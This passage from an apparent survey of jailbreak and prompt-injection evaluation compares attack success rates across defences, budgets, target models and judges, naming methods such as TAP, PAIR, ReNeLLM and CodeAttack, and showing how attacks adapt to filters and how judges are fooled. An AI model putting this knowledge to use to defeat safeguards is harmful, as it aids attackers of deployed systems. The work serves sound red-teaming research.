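| | PromptGuard | 99% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks the attacker isn't meant to know about | MELON | 95% |
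| | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2%, and Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted, so it isn't a success rate like the others. Nasr and colleagues caution that the tests differed too much to rank the defences.

The effect of a static set is easiest to see on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools to do jobs such as managing messages or planning travel. AgentDojo comes with static attacks only, though testers can add their own. Nasr and colleagues compared one of the supplied attacks with their automated search, which had up to 800 tries at each of 80 scenarios:

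| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

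On GPT-5 Mini the static attack never succeeded, even with no defence. A developer who added any of these defences to that model could truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%, even though the defence did not cause it. On Gemini the static attack shows that Spotlighting hardly helps, but it makes MELON look perfect.

PIGuard did best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, down from 74% without a defence. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the filter blocking too much.

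The study left out one promising type of defence, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues explain that their attack would necessarily fail in most of the chosen scenarios, because planted instructions can't alter a plan already made. They add that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks. Even so, the 12 failures don't show that every defence against prompt injection is hopeless.

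### People against automated search

The human testers came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favours the humans because it pools the efforts of up to several hundred people against a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The results support using both human testers and the search, but they don't show that a typical human tester is better.

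The success rate can also be very low even when one participant among hundreds breaks a defence. In the competition's tests of the Protect AI filter with GPT-5, the share of successful submissions rounds to 0.0%. Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge, which would mean that each success there took more than 2,000 submissions on average. The low rate doesn't change the conclusion that the defence can fail, but it matters a great deal to a company that can block an attacker after ten tries.

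### Can a tool do the adapting?

Adaptive attacks take a lot of work, and their results depend on who carries them out. In the ICLR 2018 study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues. Published code removes much of that work, and Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all 13 defences they studied. Skill is harder to supply than code. The designers of those 13 defences overlooked weaknesses that Tramèr and colleagues found with known techniques.

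Tailoring also makes results hard to compare, because one defence may score higher only because its attacker tried less hard. This is one reason to use AutoAttack, which is the same for every defence and has no settings to tune. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced it, points out that even researchers who try to follow the evaluation guidelines can make mistakes. Fixed tests remain popular. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the advice of Carlini and colleagues to use adaptive attacks, and then measures robustness with AutoAttack.

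But a fixed test compares defences fairly only if its estimates are about equally close to each defence's true robustness. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust, as the rounding step does with PGD. AutoAttack had also been tested on four of the 13 defences they studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that their tailored attacks broke completely. AutoAttack also can't run directly on many defences that detect and reject suspicious images. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can evaluate defences comprehensively.

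Adaptive AutoAttack, a tool introduced in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), automates part of the work by assembling an attack from known components. It first tries removing layers of the network or replacing their gradients with BPDA, and keeps the version that is easiest to attack. It then searches for a good combination of attack, settings and loss function, testing many candidates on a few images and the best ones on more. Finally, it checks each altered image against the original model. In the rounding example, such a tool could remove the rounding step, find 0.46 with PGD and confirm that the defended model gets it wrong.

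The tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defended models, and did about as well or slightly better on the other 14. This is good evidence that automated search can do much of the routine adapting. However, it can only combine parts already in its library, so if breaking a defence requires a new kind of loss function, a person has to write it first. Yao and colleagues say that automated methods still cannot invent truly new attacks.

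*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a different tool with almost the same name. It adapts its starting points to the model and stops attacking images that seem too hard. On nearly 50 defended models, Liu, Cheng and colleagues report lower robust accuracy than earlier methods with about a tenth of the iterations. But the attack still follows the model's own gradients, so it cannot repair a masked gradient. It may also abandon images on which a tailored attack would succeed.

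An attack on a language model can use the target's responses to adapt to a defence without anyone redesigning the attack. On Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against the defence MELON in 76% of scenarios when the attacker had no description of it, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of how it works. Most of the search's success in this case therefore came from trial and feedback, but a tester who withheld the description would have judged MELON considerably safer than it was.

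## Which attacks on language models come out ahead when budgets are equal?

Which attack comes out ahead depends on the size of the budget. An attack that leads with five tries per request can trail with 50, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of tries.

### Success within K tries

Suppose an attack has a probability $p$ of succeeding on a request at each try, and one try doesn't affect the next. It fails $K$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^K$, so it succeeds at least once with probability

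$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Now take two attacks. Attack A succeeds 30% of the time per try on half the requests and never succeeds on the rest. Attack B succeeds 5% of the time on every request. Over all the requests, A's success rate after $K$ tries is $\tfrac12(1-0.7^K)$ and B's is $1-0.95^K$:

| Tries per request | 1 | 5 | 13 | 14 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 15% | 42% | 49.5% | 49.7% | 50% |
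| Attack B | 5% | 23% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 92% |

A leads for the first 13 tries, then B leads. Someone who stopped at five tries would choose A without learning that it can't get past 50%.

The formula applies to each request separately, and the results are then averaged. A's average success rate per try is 15%, and putting that average into the formula instead would predict a 56% success rate after five tries and almost 100% after 50.

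Real attacks fit the formula only roughly, and those that send random variations of a request come closest. An attack that uses a second model to revise its prompts may improve after each refusal or keep repeating an approach that fails, so a tester has to measure its curve.

### Eleven attacks, one budget

*Fair ASR* measures such curves for 11 black-box attacks. Three are sets of fixed templates, one (Best-of-N) samples random variations, and seven use an attacker model. Each attack gets up to 100 target calls per request and stops at its first success. Refusals and any responses an attack collects while warming up count as calls. Each try uses a new prompt because the target always picks its most likely next word, so repeating a prompt would produce the same response.

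On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, an attacker-model method called TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After 100 calls, it trailed by 91.5% to 96.0%. The test used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, so the first gap is 34 requests and the second only nine. Nine requests would be weak evidence alone, but the order also reversed on a second collection, JailbreakBench, when *Fair ASR* averaged over five target models. These are the average success rates, in percent, for five of the attacks:

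| Target calls | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Best-of-N | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 65.4 | 77.2 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 | 47.8 | 54.4 |

PAIR's rank changed the most across budgets. Among the eight attacks that don't rely on fixed templates, it ranked last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. ReNeLLM ranked first at every budget.

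A second measure is the average number of target calls per request, with a failure counted as the whole budget. This avoids the problem of averages that leave out failures, which we saw with query attacks on images. The average also equals the area above the success curve:

$$\text{average calls} = \sum_{b=0}^{B-1}\big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(b)\big)$$

Here $B$ is the budget and $\mathrm{ASR}(b)$ is the success rate after $b$ calls. Attacks A and B above average 3.9 and 4.5 calls with a budget of five, and 26.7 and 18.5 calls with a budget of 50. The ranking by this measure can therefore also reverse as the budget changes.

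The full results on HarmBench show how much the targets differ. The figures are success rates in percent, after 100 target calls or after one call per template:

| Attack | Family | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 8 templates | 56.5 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 24.1 |
| CipherChat | 5 templates | 84.5 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 76.5 | 96.0 | 88.5 |
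| CodeAttack | 8 templates | 95.5 | 96.0 | 89.5 | 83.5 | 89.0 | 90.7 |
| Best-of-N | Repeated sampling | 96.0 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 71.0 | 54.5 | 81.3 |
| AutoDAN | Attacker model | 29.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 | 11.0 | 29.5 | 27.7 |
| GPTFuzzer | Attacker model | 78.5 | 82.5 | 27.0 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 43.7 |
| PAIR | Attacker model | 79.5 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 78.5 | 60.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Attacker model | 92.0 | 89.5 | 38.5 | 16.0 | 72.5 | 61.7 |
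| Rainbow Teaming | Attacker model | 96.0 | 98.0 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 63.0 | 65.9 |
| TAP | Attacker model | 91.5 | 94.5 | 58.0 | 22.5 | 85.0 | 70.3 |
| ReNeLLM | Attacker model | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |

Simple methods did well. Best-of-N and two of the three template sets had higher averages than every attacker-model method except ReNeLLM. Those two template sets used at most eight calls.

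However, Best-of-N leads TAP only because of its results on OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. On the other three targets, TAP averages 90% and Best-of-N averages 81%. A developer whose model behaves like GPT-4o would do better to test it with TAP.

Rainbow Teaming's zero on gpt-oss-120b looks more like a faulty run than a real result, because the same attack succeeded on 47% of the JailbreakBench requests on that model. Without that model, Rainbow Teaming and TAP are practically tied.

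*Fair ASR* checked the curves by resampling the requests 2,000 times for two of the targets, and the general pattern held. Resampling doesn't show how much the scores would change if someone ran the attacks again, but a second HarmBench table may indicate this. It reports results with a different attacker model. Best-of-N doesn't use an attacker model, yet its average in that table is 78.4% instead of 81.3%, and its score on gpt-oss-20b is 6.5 points lower. If these differences come from a rerun, a gap of a few points between two attacks is very weak evidence that one is better.

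### Simple attacks on newer models

*Fair ASR* also ran four of the attacks on three newer commercial models. Each attack had 20 target calls for each of 100 JailbreakBench requests, and a different, stricter judge scored the responses. The two gpt-oss models went through the same test, which makes a comparison possible. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Attack | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
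|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 86 | 76 | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| Best-of-N | 33 | 36 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| TAP | 60 | 31 | 50 | 12 | 43 |
| ReNeLLM | 96 | 83 | 31 | 54 | 21 |

The simple methods no longer do as well as the others. CodeAttack uses only eight calls, so the smaller budget can't explain its decline. Best-of-N might recover with more calls, since its average in the earlier test doubled between 10 and 100 calls, but it starts from a very low level.

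No attack leads on all three commercial models. TAP does best on GPT-5 and Claude, and ReNeLLM does best on Gemini. Averaged over the three models, ReNeLLM and TAP are almost level at 35%, and ReNeLLM no longer has the large lead it had on the older targets.

### What the attacker model costs

Target calls leave out the work of the attacker model, which *Fair ASR* counts separately. The next table shows how many target calls each method needs to reach a given success rate on Llama-3.1-8B with JailbreakBench requests, and how many attacker calls it makes per request on average by then:

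| Attack | Target calls for 60% | Attacker calls | Target calls for 90% | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.2 | not reached | – |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.6 | not reached | – |

ReNeLLM saves target calls by making many attacker calls before it queries the target. An attack is a sensible choice unless another attack needs fewer calls of one kind and no more of the other. At 60%, the first four attacks pass this test. AutoDAN-Turbo doesn't, because PAIR needs fewer calls of both kinds. At 90%, only ReNeLLM and Rainbow Teaming are left.

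The quality of the attacker model matters too. *Fair ASR* used Qwen2.5-7B and then repeated the tests with Mistral-7B. With Mistral, AutoDAN's average on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. On JailbreakBench, Rainbow Teaming led TAP by 77.2% to 71.6% with Qwen but trailed by 66.4% to 68.8% with Mistral. Both attacker models are small. A stronger one might get much better results from the same number of target calls, but the study doesn't test this.

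### What should a budget count?

Researchers disagree about which unit to use for the budget. *Fair ASR* argues for counting calls to the target model, because every black-box attack makes them and anyone can count them. Providers also limit these calls, and may suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious prompts. The paper concedes in its conclusion that this count leaves out the length and price of each call and the work of writing templates.

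Others add up all the computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations that a computer performs. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, use a common estimate:

$$\text{FLOPs} = 2 \times \text{tokens} \times \text{parameters}$$

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the same unit can measure white-box attacks, which may need many gradients and few complete responses.

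Which of two attacks uses fewer FLOPs can depend on the size of the target model. Suppose attack X makes 1 target call and 17 attacker calls per request, while attack Y makes 13 target calls and 7 attacker calls. Every call uses 1,000 tokens, and the attacker model has 7 billion parameters, so each attacker call takes 14 trillion FLOPs.

| Target size | X, trillion FLOPs | Y, trillion FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
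| 1 billion parameters | 240 | 124 |
| 70 billion parameters | 378 | 1,918 |

Y uses less computation than X against the small target but more against the large one. If the developer keeps the target's size secret, outsiders can't tell which attack used less computation. This is the main practical objection to comparing attacks by FLOPs on commercial models.

Tokens are easier to count. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research with its own experiments, measured the tokens and time that 13 attacks used on Llama-3-8B. The last column below divides the tokens by the success rate on the same model, assuming that the token figures are averages over all requests, failures included:

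| Attack | Tokens | Seconds | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttacker | 889 | 15 | 57.5% | 1,500 |
| ReNeLLM | 5,682 | 48 | 66.0% | 8,600 |
| Best-of-N | 28,781 | 127 | 11.0% | 262,000 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 57,205 | 428 | 40.0% | 143,000 |
| PAIR | 74,162 | 112 | 37.0% | 200,000 |
| ActorBreaker | 81,789 | 336 | 68.0% | 120,000 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 444,005 | 668 | 97.0% | 458,000 |

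Best-of-N uses about a third as many tokens as ActorBreaker, which spreads its attack over a conversation, but more than twice as many per success. Ranking attacks by time changes the order again, since PAIR uses more tokens than AutoDAN-Turbo but finishes in about a quarter of the time. A token also takes far more computation on a large model than on a small one, so adding target and attacker tokens together hides part of the difference in computation between attacks.

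An evaluation that reports target calls, attacker calls and tokens separately lets readers work out the cost at their own prices. Converting calls, computing time and wages to money would put them on a single scale, but prices change and vary between providers, which makes old results hard to compare with new ones. The loss of an account also has no list price.

### The same fluency limit for every attack

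Some attacks also produce strings that no person would write, which a simple filter can catch. Boreiko and colleagues therefore hold every attack to the same limit on how strange its prompts can look, much as image researchers hold attacks to the same limit on perturbation size.

Their measure is perplexity, which is high when a text is unlikely. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. From these counts they estimate $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$, the probability that token $w_n$ follows token $w_{n-1}$. For a stretch of $W$ tokens,

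$$\text{perplexity} = \Big(\prod_{n=2}^{W} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\Big)^{1/(W-1)}$$

If four tokens form three pairs with probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, the product of the inverse probabilities is 1,000,000 and the perplexity is its cube root, 100. The filter checks every stretch of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if the perplexity of any stretch reaches 38,276. This threshold is lenient, since 99.9% of the stretches in ordinary text pass.

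A count of token pairs doesn't depend on the target model, so the limit is the same for every model. But the filter rejected 0.3% of the HarmBench requests in English, none in Chinese and 69% in Finnish, so the limit is reasonable mainly for attacks in English.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests. They tested each attack without the filter, with the filter, and again after adapting the attack to it. These are the average success rates:

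| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The printed average for GCG with the filter is 9%, but this is the sum of the ten results, not their mean. If the attacks had not been adapted to the filter, the strongest one would have ranked last. After adaptation, they ranked in the same order as without the filter, and PRS also used the least computation.

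Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks that search token by token, such as PRS and GCG, significantly outperform those that use an attacker model. The evidence comes mostly from PRS. GCG leads AutoDAN by only five points, and on several Llama models both are close to zero. The comparison holds attacks to the same standard of fluency but doesn't equalise their access to the target. PRS uses the probabilities that the target gives to its next token, which many commercial services don't reveal.

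PAIR's results also show that an attack's success rate in one test is a poor guide to its success in another. On Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests in Boreiko and colleagues' study and on 79.5% in *Fair ASR*. The budget can't explain the gap, because Boreiko and colleagues allowed PAIR up to 60 prompts per request, and in *Fair ASR* it passed 60% on JailbreakBench within 13. But they gave the target a safety instruction and used a different attacker model and judge.

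A fixed FLOPs budget can make a defence look safer than it is. In a smaller test on Llama2-7b, with 50 requests, Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses the target model itself to compute perplexity. PRS, adapted to each filter, succeeded on 62% of requests in both cases, but the second filter increased the computation the attack typically needed by a factor of about 4.5. A tester with a fixed budget might run out before finding the jailbreaks and call the second filter safer, although it is no safer against an attacker with enough computation.

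### Why precomputed attacks look free

A FLOPs count leaves out any work done before the attack starts. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would therefore count as an attack with zero FLOPs, however much work it took to produce. PRS and AutoDAN both begin from ready-made text, so their FLOPs counts are too low. Counting calls to the target model has the same weakness, since CodeAttack's eight calls per request don't include the work of finding eight templates worth trying.

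The target calls used to develop an attack matter less the more often people reuse it. If developing a set of eight templates took 5,000 calls, that would add 50 calls per request for someone with 100 requests, but half a call for someone with 10,000. An attacker who downloads the templates makes none of those calls. It is therefore fair to leave them out when predicting what such an attacker can do, but not when comparing methods of finding new jailbreaks.

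Boreiko and colleagues argue that ready-made text has limited value because developers will probably train newer models to resist it. The results in *Fair ASR* partly support this. CipherChat and CodeAttack, published in 2023 and 2024, still succeeded on 77–92% of the HarmBench requests on the gpt-oss models of 2025, but CodeAttack succeeded on only 11–33% on the three newer commercial models.

### Thirty attacks on ten targets

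The choice of target can matter as much as the budget. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to turn published descriptions of 30 attacks into working code. They then ran all 30 on ten models with the same judge and requests from AdvBench, another standard collection. These were the results on three of the models:

| Target | Average success | Range | Attacks that never succeeded |
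|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50–100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0–94% | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0–82% | 15 |

Every attack works on GPT-3.5-Turbo at least half the time, and several reach 100%, so that model is a poor test of which attack is stronger. GPT-5.1 can look almost completely safe or almost defenceless, depending on the attack. Averages can also mislead. GPT-OSS-120B stopped half the attacks completely, but one succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. One attack succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, 94% on GPT-5.1 and 100% on Qwen3-14B.

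Fang and colleagues also compared families of attack. Attacks that revise their prompts using the target's responses did best over all ten targets, averaging 60.3%. On GPT-4 they scored 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for repeated sampling, but on GPT-5.1 they scored 26.8%, compared with 50.9%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the value of feedback depends on how much a model's refusals reveal.

A single unusually effective attack could have produced the whole reversal on GPT-5.1. The sampling family has only five attacks, and two of them are variants of the same one, with success rates of 94% and 90%. The other three must average about 24%, slightly less than the average for attacks that use feedback.

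*Jailbreak Foundry* did not give attacks equal budgets. It kept the settings from each attack's own paper, so some attacks sent a single prompt per request while others made many tries. This may explain part of the spread in success rates on GPT-5.1. TAP is one of the six attacks that never succeeded on that model, but in *Fair ASR* it reached 50% on GPT-5 with 20 calls. The two tests also used different versions of the target and different requests, so we can't tell how much the budget contributed.

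The copies' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual rates typically differed by 5.7 points in either direction and ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above. Small gaps between attacks may therefore come from how the attacks were copied.

### How concentrated is an attack's success?

An average over several targets can't show whether an attack works moderately well on all of them or very well on a few. Xu and colleagues measure this with an index borrowed from economics, where it shows whether a few firms dominate a market. If an attack's success rates on $N$ models are $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$, the index is

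$$\mathrm{CIPA} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\right)^2$$

It ranges from $1/N$, for an attack that does equally well on all $N$ models, to 1, for an attack that works on only one. For example, two attacks tested on four models could both have an average success rate of 40%, but the value would be 0.25 if the rate was 40% on each model and 0.5 if the rates were 80%, 80%, 0% and 0%.

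Rates of 5% on all four models also give 0.25, so a low index doesn't mean that an attack is any good. The index depends only on how much the rates vary relative to their average. If $v$ is their standard deviation divided by their mean, the index equals $(1+v^2)/N$. One has to read it together with the average, and preferably with the lowest rate. Xu and colleagues tested ten models, so the lowest possible value is 0.10:

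| Attack | Average success | Lowest on any model | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 0% | 0.12 |
| ActorBreaker | 61.4% | 25% | 0.11 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7% | 0% | 0.16 |
| CodeAttacker | 54.6% | 28% | 0.11 |
| Best-of-N | 18.1% | 3.5% | 0.16 |

LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% on the other four. Best-of-N has the same index, but its average success rate is less than a third of LLM-Adaptive's. ReNeLLM has the highest average but failed completely on Qwen2.5-Max, which barely affects its index. Someone who had to pick one attack for an unknown target might reasonably prefer ActorBreaker or CodeAttacker. However, the attacks had very unequal budgets, and the number of tokens they used on Llama-3-8B differed by a factor of 500.

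Newer models are not always harder to attack. Xu and colleagues conclude that recent models are far more robust than older ones, and this is true of some, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, on which the 13 attacks had average success rates of 23% and 17%. But the same attacks averaged 62% on Qwen3-235B from 2025, slightly more than on GPT-3.5-Turbo from 2023. In the study by Boreiko and colleagues, adapted PRS succeeded on 63% of requests on Llama2-7b and on 96% on the later Llama-3.1-8B.

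An attacker can make fewer calls to a target model by preparing prompts on another model first. When Xu and colleagues tested this, LLM-Adaptive had the highest average success rate, at 43%. GPTFuzzer averaged 52% when it attacked the target directly, but only 8% with prompts prepared on another model. Prompts from some methods, including PAIR, succeeded more often on the target than on the model used to prepare them, probably because the target was often less well defended.

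Xu and colleagues also rate attacks for stability. They made ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions and measured how much the outcomes varied for each question. ReNeLLM was the least stable attack, which they count as a weakness. This variation is a weakness for an attacker with only one try, but it helps an attacker who can try again. An attack that always fails is perfectly stable, while one that succeeds 30% of the time on a question has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries.

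## How much do the judge and the test settings decide which attack wins?

The choice of judge can move an attack from first place to last. The target's settings, such as its system prompt, can change success rates just as much, but in tests so far they have less often changed which attack wins.

### What each kind of judge mistakes for success

A keyword judge counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase such as "I'm sorry". It therefore accepts gibberish and off-topic replies, and it rejects harmful answers that include an apology. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared a keyword judge and GPT-4 with three expert annotators on 100 responses. The success counts implied by the reported error rates are 38 for the annotators, 36 for GPT-4 and 66 for the keyword judge.

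Classifiers make different mistakes depending on what they learned to detect. A moderation classifier detects toxic content, so it may flag an insult that doesn't answer the request and pass dangerous instructions written in neutral language. The HarmBench classifier is more suitable because its developers trained it to recognise whether a response carries out a specified harmful request.

A general-purpose language model can also judge answers by following a scoring guide, though it may accept a wrong answer that is detailed and confident. Rando and colleagues add that an attacker can fool the judge, and that a defence whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same responses.

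Human judgement is the usual reference, but it is slow and expensive. Non-experts may also be unable to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

### Scoring a response with StrongREJECT

The best-known scoring guide comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The judge first decides whether the response is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$). It then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. Writing these ratings as $s$ and $c$ and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives

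$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Suppose a response isn't a refusal and gets 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness. Its score is (4 + 2 − 2)/8 = 0.5. If a success needs a score above 0.5, this response just fails, and one more point on either rating would make it pass. Dividing each rating by 5 and averaging, without the rescaling, would give 0.6 and wrongly count the response as a success.

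Souly and colleagues tested judges on 1,361 responses produced with 17 jailbreaks. Five people rated each response, and the median was the reference score. The table shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the human one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how well its ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking:

| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|
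| Refusal keywords | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| PAIR's scoring prompt | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT guide | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| Small model trained on StrongREJECT scores | −0.02 | 0.90 |

The keyword ranking came closer to reversing the human ranking than to matching it. The choice of target models may have contributed. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the first three models, so Souly and colleagues added a fourth without safety training. A jailbreak can only make that model's answers worse, so people probably ranked the jailbreaks that harmed its answers least the highest.

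The StrongREJECT team ran this comparison, but a later one supports the main result. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of responses that people had labelled. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately, agreed with the labels most often, at 92.3% and 95.2%. StrongREJECT came second on both sets. The first set came from the JADES team and the second from the team behind a rival judge, JailMeter. JADES led on both, so its lead can't be due only to being tested on its own data.

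### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show what the choice of judge does to a ranking. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with 50 requests from AdvBench. The first judge used keywords. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and the third was Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT guide. These are the average success rates over the three models, in percent:

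| Attack | Responses per request | Keywords | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource translation | 4 | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | Up to 9 | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | Up to 25 | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| PAP | 5 | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| ICA | 1 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
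| Request unchanged | 1 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

The translation attack, which puts requests into languages for which models have little training text, ranks first under two judges and last under the third. The rank correlation between the keyword and Qwen3 judges is about −0.45. Eight attacks are too few to show that the two rankings tend to be opposites, but they clearly don't agree.

The keyword judge is probably wrong about the translation attack. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses chosen for the classifier on Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% for requests to GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic, the responses were mostly empty or incoherent.

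It is less clear which judge is right about the other attacks. DeepInception, which uses fictional scenarios, never succeeded according to the classifier but succeeded on 37.3% of requests according to Qwen3. Nobody labelled these responses independently, and the two judges may define success differently.

PAP's first place with Qwen3 as the judge also needs checking, because the attack uses Qwen3 to write its persuasive prompts. On Vicuna, Qwen3 gave PAP's result the top score for all 50 requests. For four of them, the keyword judge had found a refusal phrase in every response. Harmful answers can also contain such phrases, so this doesn't prove that Qwen3 was wrong.

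Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks had unequal budgets and that the judges selected responses differently. The keyword judge counted a success if any response passed, Qwen3 used the highest-scoring response, and the classifier saw only one response, chosen by a separate scoring model. The columns therefore compare whole procedures, including how each one picks a response. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the experiment only once and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. Chance still doesn't plausibly explain the translation result, which was 144 successes out of 150 under one judge and 4 under another.

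An earlier account of the experiment left out the rescaling step in the StrongREJECT formula, and Nguyen and colleagues say the code still needs checking. The published average scores suggest that the code was right, because each score multiplied by 50 is a multiple of 1/8, as the rescaled formula requires.

The number of responses each attack can produce can reverse a ranking even when the judge stays the same. On Vicuna, with Qwen3 as the judge, rewriting led DeepInception by 64% to 32%. When both attacks were limited to five responses per request, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. But rewriting also ran one search instead of five separate ones, so the response limit may not explain the whole change.

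### When do a judge's errors change the ranking?

An inaccurate judge doesn't necessarily change the order of the attacks. Let $\alpha$ be an attack's true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported success rate is

$$\text{reported ASR} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose attack A succeeds on 30% of requests and attack B on 10%. With a judge that accepts 90% of successes ($t$) and 5% of failures ($f$), the measured rates are 30.5% for A and 13.5% for B. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 17, but A still scores higher. Now suppose the judge accepts 40% of B's failures, because most of them are fluent replies that don't answer the request. B's measured rate rises to 45%, which is higher than A's.

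A judge changes the order of two attacks only if it treats their responses differently, and its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it does. In Mu's second set, people labelled 73 of 330 responses as successes. The figures for JailbreakBench's judge imply that it counted 85. The two success rates are close, at 22% and 26%, but 30 of the 85 were wrong. If most of those 30 came from one of the eight attacks in the set, that attack could rise several places in the ranking.

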